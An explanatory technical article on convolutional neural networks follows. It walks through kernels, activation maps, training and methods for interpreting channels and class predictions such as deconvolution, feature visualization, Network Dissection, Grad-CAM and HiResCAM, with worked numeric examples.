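# Inspecting convolutional networks through activation maps and kernels, and why their features are hard to predict before training

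## What a convolutional network computes and which parts can be inspected

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns a grid of numbers, most often a photograph, into a prediction, such as the name of the object in the picture. It has a stack of layers, and in the convolutional layers, small arrays of weights called kernels (or filters) slide across the grid and produce new grids. In 1969 Kunihiko Fukushima described an image network with shared weights that were not trained. In 1988 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a system that read handwritten digits using 18 hand-designed kernels, and only the layers after those kernels learned from examples. By 1989 the group was training whole networks, including the kernels, which is now the usual practice.

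People who train a kernel, unlike those who design one, have to find out afterward what it does, and there may be many numbers to examine. AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), has 60 million parameters (weights and other trained numbers), all set by training on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

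### From pixels to an activation map

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, and a colour image is three such grids, for red, green and blue. Take a greyscale patch of five by five pixels in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The three left columns are dark and the two right columns are bright, so the patch contains a vertical edge. The kernel is three by three, and each row is −1, 0, 1.

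```
patch              kernel           activation map

0 0 0 1 1          -1  0  1         0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1          -1  0  1         0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1          -1  0  1         0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1
```

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the procedure. The network places the kernel over part of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, records the sum of the products, and moves the kernel one step. At the far left, the kernel covers three dark columns and the sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers two dark columns followed by a bright one, so each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the three rows add up to 3. After another step, it covers a dark column followed by two bright ones, and the sum is 3 again. The rows of the patch are all alike, so the same three sums result at each height.

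The resulting grid is an activation map, which shows where brightness rises from left to right. A uniformly bright patch gives 0 everywhere because the −1 and the 1 cancel, so the map does not show where the image is bright. A patch that goes from bright to dark gives −3. The edge appears as a band two positions wide because the kernel straddles it in two placements.

This kernel is the Prewitt operator, a classical edge detector. One row would be enough to measure the difference, but averaging over three identical rows suppresses noise, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook with largely AI-generated prose and code. He compared a single row with the full kernel on a flat, noisy region, scaling both to respond equally to an ideal edge. The output had a standard deviation of 20.93 for the single row and 12.29 for the full kernel.

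In mathematics, "convolution" means rotating the kernel by 180 degrees before sliding it, which here would turn the 3s into −3s. Most software skips the rotation and so computes a correlation. Dumoulin and Visin note that the two are interchangeable when the kernel is learned, since training can produce the rotated version. Anyone comparing a stored kernel with its map still has to know which one the software computes, or every sign may come out reversed.

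The map is smaller than the patch because the kernel has only three possible placements along each side. For an input of width i and a kernel of width k, the output has width i − k + 1. This shrinkage adds up over layers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, gives an example in which ten layers of 5 × 5 kernels reduce a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, removing 30% of it. Designers therefore often add a border of p zeros on every side (padding). They may also move the kernel s pixels at a time (the stride), and the width is then (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, with the division rounded down. Both settings are needed to trace a spot on a map back to a place in the image. Padding can also create edges that the image does not have. With one row of zeros around the example patch, the middle rows of the map become 0, 0, 3, 3, −3. The −3 appears where the bright right-hand side meets the added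 black border.

After the sliding sum, the layer adds a constant called the bias and applies an activation function to every value. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A bias of −1 would turn the row 0, 3, 3 into −1, 2, 2, and ReLU would make it 0, 2, 2, so the bias acts as a threshold. Sometimes a unit gets stuck at 0, which an inspector sees as a blank map. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, by the physicists Spielman and Zwolak (2026), lists this failure, usually called "dying ReLU". The example uses a bias of 0 from here on.

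### Channels and the size of a layer

The outputs of one kernel at all positions form an activation map, also called a channel. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of channels. On a colour image, each kernel has a separate slice of weights for red, green and blue, so a "3 × 3 kernel" holds 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The layer adds the results from the three slices into a single number at each position.

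A layer's weights form an array with four dimensions: height, width, input channels and output channels. A first layer with 64 kernels has an array of shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 64, or 1,728 weights, plus 64 biases. A second layer that takes those 64 channels and outputs 128 has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights. The order of the dimensions varies between programs (PyTorch, a widely used library, puts output channels first), and slicing along the wrong dimension mixes weights from different kernels, so the resulting image doesn't show any single kernel.

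These counts are low because the same kernel serves every position. A 3 × 3 kernel on one input channel has 9 weights whatever the size of the image, while a layer that connects every pixel to every output needs 256 weights per output for an image of only 16 × 16. Sharing the kernel also means that, with a stride of 1, shifting the image by two pixels shifts the activation map by two pixels, except at the borders. Birchfield tested the benefit of this by training two small networks, one convolutional and one not, to tell a plus sign from a circle. The shapes were near the centre of the image in training and near the corners in the test. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but on the test images the convolutional network got 100% right and the other got 73.3%. The convolutional network also took the maximum of each final map over all positions, which discards location,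 so the result is due to the kernels and this step together.

### From maps to a class score

Convolutional layers often have pooling layers between them, which shrink each map separately. Max pooling with a 2 × 2 window keeps the largest value in each block of four and halves the height and width. Birchfield's rule of thumb is to double the number of channels in the layer that follows.

Pooling also widens the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one activation. In a first layer of 3 × 3 kernels, that region is 3 × 3 pixels. A second such layer on top has a receptive field of 5 × 5, because each of its kernels covers three neighbouring windows in each direction, and a third has 7 × 7. With a 2 × 2 pooling layer between the first and second, the second layer's receptive field grows to 8 × 8. No activation can depend on anything outside its receptive field, so a channel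 with a 5 × 5 field cannot detect a face 100 pixels wide. According to Spielman and Zwolak, early layers tend to capture edges and blobs, intermediate ones textures and repeated stripes, and deep ones whatever best separates the classes.

The maps of the last convolutional layer are the final activation maps. Many networks average each of these maps, which leaves one number per channel. This step is called global average pooling. If the worked example were a complete network with a single channel, its map of three 0s and six 3s would average to 2. To compute the score (also called a logit) for each class, the final linear layer multiplies each channel's average by a weight for that class, sums the results and adds a bias. In the example, if the classes "edge" and "no edge" have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and no bias, their scores are 1 and −1.

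The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives 0.88 for "edge" and 0.12 for "no edge".

The class score here is a weighted sum of averaged maps, so applying the same weights to the maps before averaging shows how much each location contributed to the score. The result is called a class activation map. In AlexNet, the last convolutional maps instead feed into fully connected layers, where every output has its own weight for every input, so it is harder to trace how a map affects a score.

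### How training sets the weights

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. Classification usually uses the cross-entropy cost, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples. If the correct label for the patch is "edge", the cost is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If it is "no edge", the cost is about 2.13.

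Gradient descent lowers the cost. Backpropagation calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the cost would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the cost, and repeats this with other images, typically in batches of a few dozen or a few hundred.

With the label "edge" and a step size of 1, one training step changes each row of the kernel from −1, 0, 1 to roughly −1, 0.04, 1.08. The left-hand weights don't change because they never cover a bright pixel in this patch, so adjusting them would not affect the output. The middle column covers bright pixels in one of its three horizontal placements and the right-hand column in two, so the right-hand weights move twice as far. The right-hand weights grow because of the picture, the label and the existing weights, not because anyone chose to increase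 them.

Those earlier weights normally start as small random numbers. Starting them all at zero fails because the units in a layer then compute the same thing, receive the same gradient and stay identical. Birchfield trained a small network with four hidden units and no convolutions on a two-class problem. It reached 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, when the weights started at zero, and 100% when they started at random values.

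People choose the architecture, the labelled examples, the loss function and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, but they do not write the kernels. The cross-entropy loss is calculated from the network's outputs and the correct labels, with no separate term for the kernels. Whether a loss defined this way is enough to determine what the kernels become is a separate question.

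### Weights, activations and gradients

The weights of a trained network can be inspected to see what arithmetic each layer performs, and they are the same for every image. First-layer weights can be quite informative because they apply directly to pixels. If each row of a kernel is −1, 0, 1, one can tell without running an image that the kernel responds to brightness rising from left to right. In deeper layers, each weight applies to a channel from an earlier layer, and it means little until one knows what that channel responds to. The weights alone also don't show which images will activate a channel, or how often.

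Activations show where a channel responded to a given image and how strongly. The first layer described above has only 1,792 parameters, but it produces about 3.2 million activations on a 224 × 224 photograph when padding preserves the size. Activations do not show what a channel responded to. In the worked example, a kernel with rows 0, 0, 1, which only adds up the brightness on its right-hand side, would produce the same map as the edge detector, with 0, 3, 3 in every row. Telling the two kernels apart by their activations requires another image, such as a uniformly bright patch, on which the edge detector gives 0 and the other kernel gives 3. A strong activation may also have no bearing on the prediction if the later weights that lead from it to the class score are close to zero.

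Gradients measure how a small change in a pixel or an activation affects a class score. They come from the same calculation that training uses to find the gradient of the cost with respect to the weights. In the example, brightening the middle pixel of the fourth column by 0.06 raises the "edge" score by 0.01, and brightening the middle pixel of the second column by the same amount lowers it by 0.01. Larger changes can have effects that the gradient doesn't capture. Where ReLU has cut a negative sum to 0, a slight change has no effect and the gradient is 0, but a larger change might push the sum above zero and alter the score. An inspector therefore can't learn from a gradient what would happen if an object disappeared from the picture.

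All three kinds of number are available in full to anyone who has the network and an image, but there is no list of what they stand for. Spielman and Zwolak compared convolutional networks with a model that has such a list, an explainable boosting machine, on the task of sorting images of ultracold gas clouds by the type of disturbance in them. The boosting machine adds up learned curves, each for a named measurement, such as the depth of a dip in density, or for a pair of measurements. A physicist can plot every curve to see how the model classifies images. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 92.2%, against 87.0% for the best convolutional network. The networks were not tuned, and the rarest class had only 27 test images, so the difference is weak evidence that the boosting machine is more accurate. The approach also depended on physicists knowing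 in advance what to measure. Nobody has a comparable set of measurements for the 1,000 classes in AlexNet's photographs, which is a good reason to let a network find its own features. Spielman and Zwolak write that such features "are implicit and must be interpreted indirectly".

We can ask what any such network has learned, and whether someone who knew its architecture, training data, loss function and optimizer could have predicted this before training.

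## Finding what a channel responds to

To find out what a channel responds to, an inspector has to feed images into the network and record the channel's output. The simplest record is a picture of the channel's activation map.

### Plotting activation maps

The inspector runs an image through the network, reads out one layer's values and draws each channel's grid as a small greyscale picture. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that does this live with a webcam. The network was a near copy of AlexNet, trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Its fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 values, which the program tiles in a 16 × 16 block. The order of the tiles has no meaning, but positions within each tile correspond to positions in the image.

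Activations have no natural unit, so the person plotting them has to choose which value appears as white. If each map is scaled to its own minimum and maximum, a map that peaks at 0.003 looks as bright as one that peaks at 3. A single scale for the whole layer avoids this but makes weakly responding channels appear black. A reasonable compromise is to use one scale per channel across all the images and print the channel's maximum next to its maps.

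To match a bright cell to a part of the photograph, the inspector enlarges the map and lays it over the image. On a 227 × 227 input, each cell of a 13 × 13 map becomes about 17 pixels wide. Plotting programs often fill the gaps by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of the nearest cells. The smooth outline of a highlighted blob therefore comes from the interpolation, not the network. Each cell also depends on a much larger area than the one it covers in the overlay. AlexNet's kernel sizes and strides give a fifth-layer activation a receptive field 163 pixels wide, and the cause of a bright cell can lie anywhere in that square.

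A dead channel, whose output ReLU sets to 0 on every image, appears as a black tile. A working channel is also black on images that lack its feature, so one black tile is weak evidence. The channel is probably dead if its maximum is 0 over a large and varied set of images, and many such channels can mean that the training steps were too large. Looking at a sample of tiles is a poor way to check. Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026), in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, trained a network to sort retinal scans by disease, displayed 16 maps from each of its eight convolutional layers and found no inactive channel among these 128, but the layers have 960 channels in total. If 13 of the 256 channels in the last layer were dead, a random choice of 16 would miss all of them about 42% of the time. Recording every channel's maximum while the test images go through the network would check them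 all with little extra computation.

Yosinski and colleagues used live plots to see what channel 151 of the last convolutional layer responds to. Its map is bright where a human face appears, even when the face's size, pose, lighting or surroundings change, which a user can check by moving about in front of the camera. The channel also responds to the faces of cats and lions. ImageNet has no "face" class, so nobody could have predicted this detector from the list of classes. Many of its photographs do contain faces, however, and Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the network learned to detect them because they are useful partial evidence for the classes it does have. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on watching the maps. Showing that the class scores depend on channel 151 would require setting the channel to 0 and measuring the scores again.

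### Comparing strong and middling responses

A webcam captures only what is in the room. To search more widely, the inspector runs thousands of photographs through the network and records the channel's largest activation on each one and its location. The inspector then ranks the photographs by that activation and crops the highest-ranked ones to the activation's receptive field. These crops are the channel's top patches, and displays often show nine of them.

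The nine patches that activate a channel most strongly are less than 0.02% of the evidence in a set of, say, 50,000 photographs. The top nine images for channel 151 are all human faces, so someone who looked only at those would label it "human face" and miss that it also responds to cats and lions. Channel 2 in the same layer has dogs in all of its top nine images, but it also responds to flowers printed on a blanket.

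Top patches can also share things that have no effect on the channel. If every patch shows an animal standing on grass, either the animal or the grass could be the cause. And top patches don't show how often the channel stays inactive when the supposed feature is present. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize most earlier human studies on this point, because their raters judged a description only against the images that activated the channel most.

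Images that activate the channel moderately can show whether a description is too narrow. The inspector can divide the range from 0 to the channel's maximum into, for example, five bands and draw a few images at random from each. If the top bands show faces but the middle ones show other round, pale objects, "face" was too narrow a description. To find images that contain the supposed feature but don't activate the channel, the inspector has to collect photographs of that feature without selecting them by activation, then check how strongly the channel responds to each. Neither step can show whether the channel responds to the animal or the grass if the two always occur together in the dataset.

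### Projecting a response back to pixels

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) traces a single activation back to the pixels that produced it by running the network's operations in reverse. The reversed network, which the paper calls a deconvolutional network, needs no training of its own because it reuses the original network's kernels.

1. Run the image forward. At every max-pooling layer, record which position in each window held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
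2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to 0.
3. Unpool. Put each value back at the position that its switch gives and fill the rest of the window with zeros. If a 2 × 2 window held 1, 5, 2 and 0, the reversed value goes where the 5 was.
4. Rectify the values with ReLU.
5. Filter with the layer's own kernels, flipped vertically and horizontally. Each value then spreads back over the inputs that fed it, in proportion to the weights.
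6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, layer by layer, until the result has the size of the image.

In the edge-detector example, which has no pooling, projecting back the activation of 3 in the middle column of the map places a copy of the kernel, multiplied by 3, on the pixels that the activation covered, so each row is −3, 0, 3. For a first-layer channel, the projection is a scaled copy of the kernel for any image. In deeper layers, the switches and the rectification make the projection depend on the photograph. It resembles a faint piece of that photograph in which the structures that influenced the activation stand out.

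The nine image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel appeared to have little in common, but their projections all showed the grass in the background and left out the objects in front. To check such projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the total activity in the map. It dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. The projections also revealed a design fault in AlexNet. The first layer's stride of 4 caused repeating artefacts in the second layer's projections. After Zeiler and Fergus reduced the stride to 2 and used smaller kernels, the share of validation images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

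The projection is close to a gradient but differs from it at every ReLU. A gradient passes back wherever the ReLU's forward input was positive, while the deconvolution keeps whatever part of the backward signal is positive. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule but rejected it because the pictures were much less clear. Clarity is a weak reason to trust a picture, especially since some of the fine detail comes from the switches, which depend on the image as much as on the channel. Each projection covers only one activation, so it cannot show several channels acting together.

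### Synthesizing an image

The procedures so far depend on the photographs at hand. Feature visualization starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the channel responds strongly. The objective is either one activation or the channel's activations over all positions. Gradient ascent raises it in small steps, much as gradient descent lowers the cost in training, but the steps change the pixels and the weights stay fixed. Yosinski and colleagues write one step as

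x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

where x is the image, a the activation, η the step size and r an operation that keeps the image reasonable.

For a single activation of the edge detector, before ReLU, the gradient is the kernel. If we start from a 3 × 3 patch of uniform grey, 0.5 everywhere, with a step size of 0.1 and no r, the first step makes each row 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and raises the activation from 0 to 0.6. After five steps, each row is 0, 0.5, 1 and the activation is 3. The patch is now an edge from dark to bright, and its middle column is still grey because the kernel's weights there are 0.

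In a deep network, the same method produces a picture full of fine patterns that look meaningless but activate the channel. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) suspect that these patterns come from strides and pooling layers, which create a checkerboard in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels, though they say nobody fully understands the effect. Yosinski and colleagues offer another tentative explanation. In their network's first layer, the five kernels for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five for the finest edges. For both kinds to influence the second layer, the weights on the fine ones probably have to be larger, and those larger weights then amplify fine detail in the gradient.

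A frequency penalty reduces the noise directly. The program subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image every few steps, which weakens the fine patterns but also softens real sharp edges. A second remedy is to shift the image randomly by a few pixels, or rotate or rescale it slightly, before each step. A pattern that depends on lining up exactly with the strides loses its effect after a shift, while a dog's ear moved by one pixel still looks like an ear. A third remedy is to restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most photographic results, but an inspector can't tell whether a realistic detail comes from the channel or from the generator.

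The choice of remedy therefore affects the image. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognizable images, some with fine detail and others with only sparse outlines. Anyone inspecting one such image should consider how it would look under other settings.

Unlike selecting top patches, this method adds only what raises the activation, so the image for a grass channel should not include an animal. But one run tends to show only one version of the feature. For a channel in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Olah and colleagues obtained a picture with eyes and downward curves that looked like the top of a dog's head. They then synthesized several images together and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds to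 fur texture. Photographs from the dataset supported this, since those that excited the channel included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The extra term can introduce irrelevant details, including eyes, so the synthesized images must be checked against photographs. In other cases the varied images show unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, and no single description fits. Controlled experiments can test whether synthesized images help people predict a channel's response better than photographs do.

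### Viewing many activations at once

A layer with 512 channels would need 512 such investigations, and they would still not show which channels tend to be active together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a program that gives an overview of a whole layer. It runs a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet, picks one random position on each, away from the borders, and stores the values of all the layer's channels at that position as a list of numbers. The UMAP algorithm then places the million lists on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. The program lays a grid over the map, averages the lists in each cell and synthesizes an image for each average. It also uses the gradients of the class scores to estimate which class each cell's activations support most, and labels the cell with that class.

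In a middle layer, neighbouring cells show animal heads, then fur, then legs on various kinds of ground, then sand and water. Another region shows people, even though very few ImageNet classes are about them, which is consistent with the face channel. The atlas covers only what the sampled photographs contain, and averaging can hide a rare pattern inside a common one. Smooth paths across the map may also result from the flattening, since the original lists have hundreds of dimensions.

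### Labelling channels by overlap with known concepts

Someone still has to interpret an atlas by eye, but *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of channels. It introduced a dataset called Broden, in which people or earlier programs had marked colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. The method measures how well each channel outlines each of these concepts.

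It first collects the channel's activations at all positions in all images and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, anchoring each cell at the centre of its receptive field, and marks the pixels at or above the threshold. The score is the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels both marked and inside the concept mask, divided by the number that are either. Here is a tiny image with a threshold of 5.

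```
enlarged map     at or above 5     mask for "lamp"

0 1 2 1          . . . .           . . . .
1 6 7 2          . # # .           . . # #
0 5 8 3          . # # .           . . # #
0 1 2 1          . . . .           . . . .
```

Two pixels are in both regions and six are in at least one, so the score for this image is 2/6, or 0.33. The method adds up each count over the dataset before dividing. Suppose the channel misses a ten-pixel lamp in a second image and marks four pixels of a hat in a third. The score over all three images is then 2/(6 + 10 + 4) = 0.10. The channel gets the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04.

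That cutoff is lenient. If the marked region and the mask are equally large, they need to share only 7.7% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the value as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that even in the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of channels pass it. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of labelled channels but not the ranking of networks. This supports using the cutoff to compare networks, but it doesn't justify the label on a particular channel. Some leniency is reasonable because a channel that responds to dogs' noses would mark only a small part of a mask for "dog". But the fixed 0.5% also makes it harder for common concepts to pass. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all pixels, a channel cannot reach 0.04 for it, even if every pixel the channel marks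 has that colour.

Crowd workers judged the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Among the channels that people could interpret, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of the descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the limited range of colours and textures in Broden. The method can only choose labels from its list, and it labelled one channel "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines". An extension covered in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) also tries logical combinations such as "cat or dog". It keeps the highest-scoring expressions, joins each with every individual concept, scores the results and repeats. The resulting descriptions are longer but use the same fixed vocabulary.

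### Labelling channels with language models

In newer systems, a language model suggests the words. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the channel strongly and five chosen at random. A language model reads the names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the channel's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring entry becomes the label. For one channel, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the winning label came from the language model for 25% of channels and from the ImageNet names for the rest.

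The main test measures how often a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the channel more than a comparison image does. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE averaged 0.97 over 100 channels in each of two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect, an older method that picks labels from a fixed vocabulary using a model trained on images and captions, averaged 0.90 and 0.87 respectively.

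This test favours LINE, because the same image generator draws the pictures for the search and the evaluation. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator for the search, LINE's scores dropped but stayed above those of its rivals. They also ran a test without generated images, in which another model estimated how well each label fits each photograph, and correlated these estimates with the activations. LINE had the best overall average, but on ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet the correlation was only 0.081, where 1 is a perfect match. A label can therefore name something that strongly activates a channel and still be a poor predictor of how the channel responds to ordinary photographs. Finally, they erased the labelled object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching channel's activation close to zero, but the editing program sometimes failed to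 remove the object or left artefacts.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested five earlier methods of labelling channels with human raters. For each of 100 random channels in the last stage of ResNet-50, raters marked which of 90 photographs contained the labelled concept. The photographs covered the whole range of activations, with more weight on the informative ones. The average correlation between the raters' answers and the activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.21 across the methods. MAIA, an agent built on a large language model that can generate and edit its own test images, had the lowest average. Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model to summarize captions of the top images, did about as well as CLIP-Dissect. Linear Explanations, which picks a concept from a fixed list to fit all activations and not only the highest, had the highest average. Two of the researchers who ran the test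 had also designed this method, so a replication by others would be useful. Even a perfect label would score below 1, because yes-or-no answers cannot track graded activations exactly and the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language-model systems did worse because they describe the top images too specifically and perform inconsistently across channels.

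### Cost and blind spots

| Procedure | What it takes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maps | One forward pass per image | Anything absent from the chosen images |
| Strong and middling images | One pass over a large dataset, and time to look | Which of several things that occur together is the cause |
| Deconvolution | One forward and one backward pass per activation | Effects of several activations together |
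| Feature visualization | Many gradient steps per picture | Other versions of the feature; the influence of the settings |
| Activation atlas | A million forward passes, then one synthesis per cell | Rare patterns; the role of a single channel |
| Network Dissection | One pass over images with pixel-level labels | Concepts outside the list |
| LINE | Up to 105 generated pictures per channel | Concepts the generator cannot draw; a second, unrelated meaning |

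The expense matters most for whole layers. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, for which LINE would need about 215,000 pictures if it reused none, and generating pictures takes 88% of its computing time. MAIA cost Oikarinen and colleagues about $65 per 100 channels, or about $1,300 for the layer. They also paid $0.72 per label to have people rate the finished labels. For a few channels, spending an afternoon studying the maps for a range of photographs is cheaper and gives the inspector something to test a machine-made label against. Inspecting channels by hand may be the only option for medical and satellite images, because good generators for them may not exist.

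All seven procedures relate images to activations. Only the atlas also estimates how activations affect the class scores, but only for all the channels in a cell together, not for individual channels. An accurate label therefore doesn't show whether the later layers use the channel.

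## Tracing a classification back through the final activation maps

Many networks compute class scores from the last convolutional layer using only an average and a weighted sum, so an inspector can calculate exactly how much each channel in that layer contributes to a prediction.

### Class weights and the class activation map

When a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, a channel's contribution to a class score is its average activation times the class's weight for that channel. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, each with a 2 × 2 map, and the class "dog" has weights of 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, with no bias.

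```
channel 1     channel 2     2 × channel 1 − 1 × channel 2

4  0          0  0           8   0
0  0          0  2           0  -2
```

The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the channels contribute 2 and −0.5 and the score is 1.5. Setting channel 1 to 0 would lower the score by exactly 2. To find the effect of setting a channel in an earlier layer to 0, the inspector has to run the rest of the network again.

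These contributions show which channels matter but not where in the image they matter. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) recovers the location by swapping the order of two sums:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p) = (1/Z) Σₚ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

Here S is the class score, Aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, wₖ is the class's weight for that channel and Z is the number of positions. The inner sum on the right gives one value per position, and these values form the class activation map. In the example, the map is the grid on the right, and its mean, (8 + 0 + 0 − 2)/4 = 1.5, equals the score. The top left position raised the score for "dog" and the bottom right one lowered it. A program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and displays it as a heatmap. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of a mean,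 which multiplies the score by Z and leaves the heatmap unchanged. They also set the bias to 0. If a network has a bias, it adds to the score but doesn't belong to any position.

Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was bright on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part. But a bright region in the winning class's map need not be the reason that class won. Suppose a second class, "wolf", has weights of 2 and 1 in the example. Its map has an 8 in the top left and a 2 in the bottom right, giving a score of 2.5, so the network predicts "wolf". The top left is the brightest spot on both maps, but it adds the same amount to both scores, and the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting one map from the other leaves 0 everywhere except the bottom right,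 which accounts for the whole difference in scores. Plotting this difference therefore shows which regions led the network to choose one class over another.

Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild networks that lacked global average pooling. They removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGG (a deeper ImageNet classifier) and some of the last layers from GoogLeNet, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, a pooling step and a linear layer, and trained the modified networks further on ImageNet. The share of validation images that AlexNet misclassified rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, although adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The other two networks lost two to three percentage points of accuracy.

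They then used the maps to draw a box around the object, keeping everything above 20% of the map's maximum and enclosing the largest connected region. With five guesses per image, the rebuilt GoogLeNet failed to give both the right class and an accurate box for 43.0% of validation images, compared with 50.6% when the boxes were based on pixel gradients. The network was trained without boxes, so these results show that the maps tend to fall on the object. That makes them useful for finding objects, but it doesn't test whether a map reflects how the network calculated the score, because a correct map for a network that recognizes trains by their tracks should highlight the tracks instead of the train.

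### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to networks without global average pooling, and they need no rebuilding or retraining. It replaces the class weights with gradients:

1. Calculate the gradient of the class score, before softmax, with respect to every value in the final activation maps.
2. For each channel, average the gradient over all positions. The result, αₖ, is the channel's importance.
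3. Multiply each map by its αₖ and add the maps together.
4. Replace negative values with 0 and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In a network with global average pooling, raising one activation by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/Z and the score by wₖ/Z. The gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. In the example, α is 2/4 = 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2, which gives a grid of 2, 0, 0 and −0.5. This is the class activation map divided by 4, a factor that disappears when a plotting program scales the map to its own maximum. The only other difference is that step 4 turns the −0.5 into 0.

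Setting negative values to zero hides evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted to locate objects. Without it, their localization error with one guess per image rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. Someone investigating a wrong prediction may want to leave the step out and plot positive and negative values in different colours, because the negative values can show what lowered the correct class's score.

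### When averaging the gradient misleads

Some networks give each position in the final maps its own weight for each class score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each map's positions, so gradients with opposite signs can cancel. For example, suppose a network has a single map with two positions, whose activations are 3 and 1 and whose class weights are +1 and −1. The class score is 3 − 1 = 2, but the gradients are +1 and −1. Their average is 0, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map.

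*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) removes Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients across positions. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the channels. Suppose a single channel has activations of 3 and 1 at two positions, with weights of +1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives a blank map, while HiResCAM gives 3 and −1, which sum to the score. A blank map at least shows the inspector that something is wrong, but Grad-CAM can also give a misleading map. If the weights are +3 and −1, the average gradient is 1 and Grad-CAM gives 3 and 1, so the second position appears to support the class when it lowers the score. HiResCAM gives 9 and −1, which has the correct sign at both positions.

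Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, is exact for any network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, the gradient of the score with respect to an activation is the weight on that activation, so the map consists of the products of weights and activations that the network adds up to get the score. With several fully connected layers, the gradient also depends on which ReLUs are active for the image, and the proof no longer applies.

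| End of the network | Examples | Suitable map |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Class activation map; Grad-CAM and HiResCAM match it, apart from scale and negative values |
| One fully connected layer with a weight for every position | The altered ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 in the HiResCAM experiments | HiResCAM; Grad-CAM can be wrong |
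| Several fully connected layers | AlexNet, VGG | Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, with no guarantee for either |

The guarantee applies to positions in the final grid, not to pixels. Each position has a wide receptive field, so the image region that caused a bright spot may still lie beside it.

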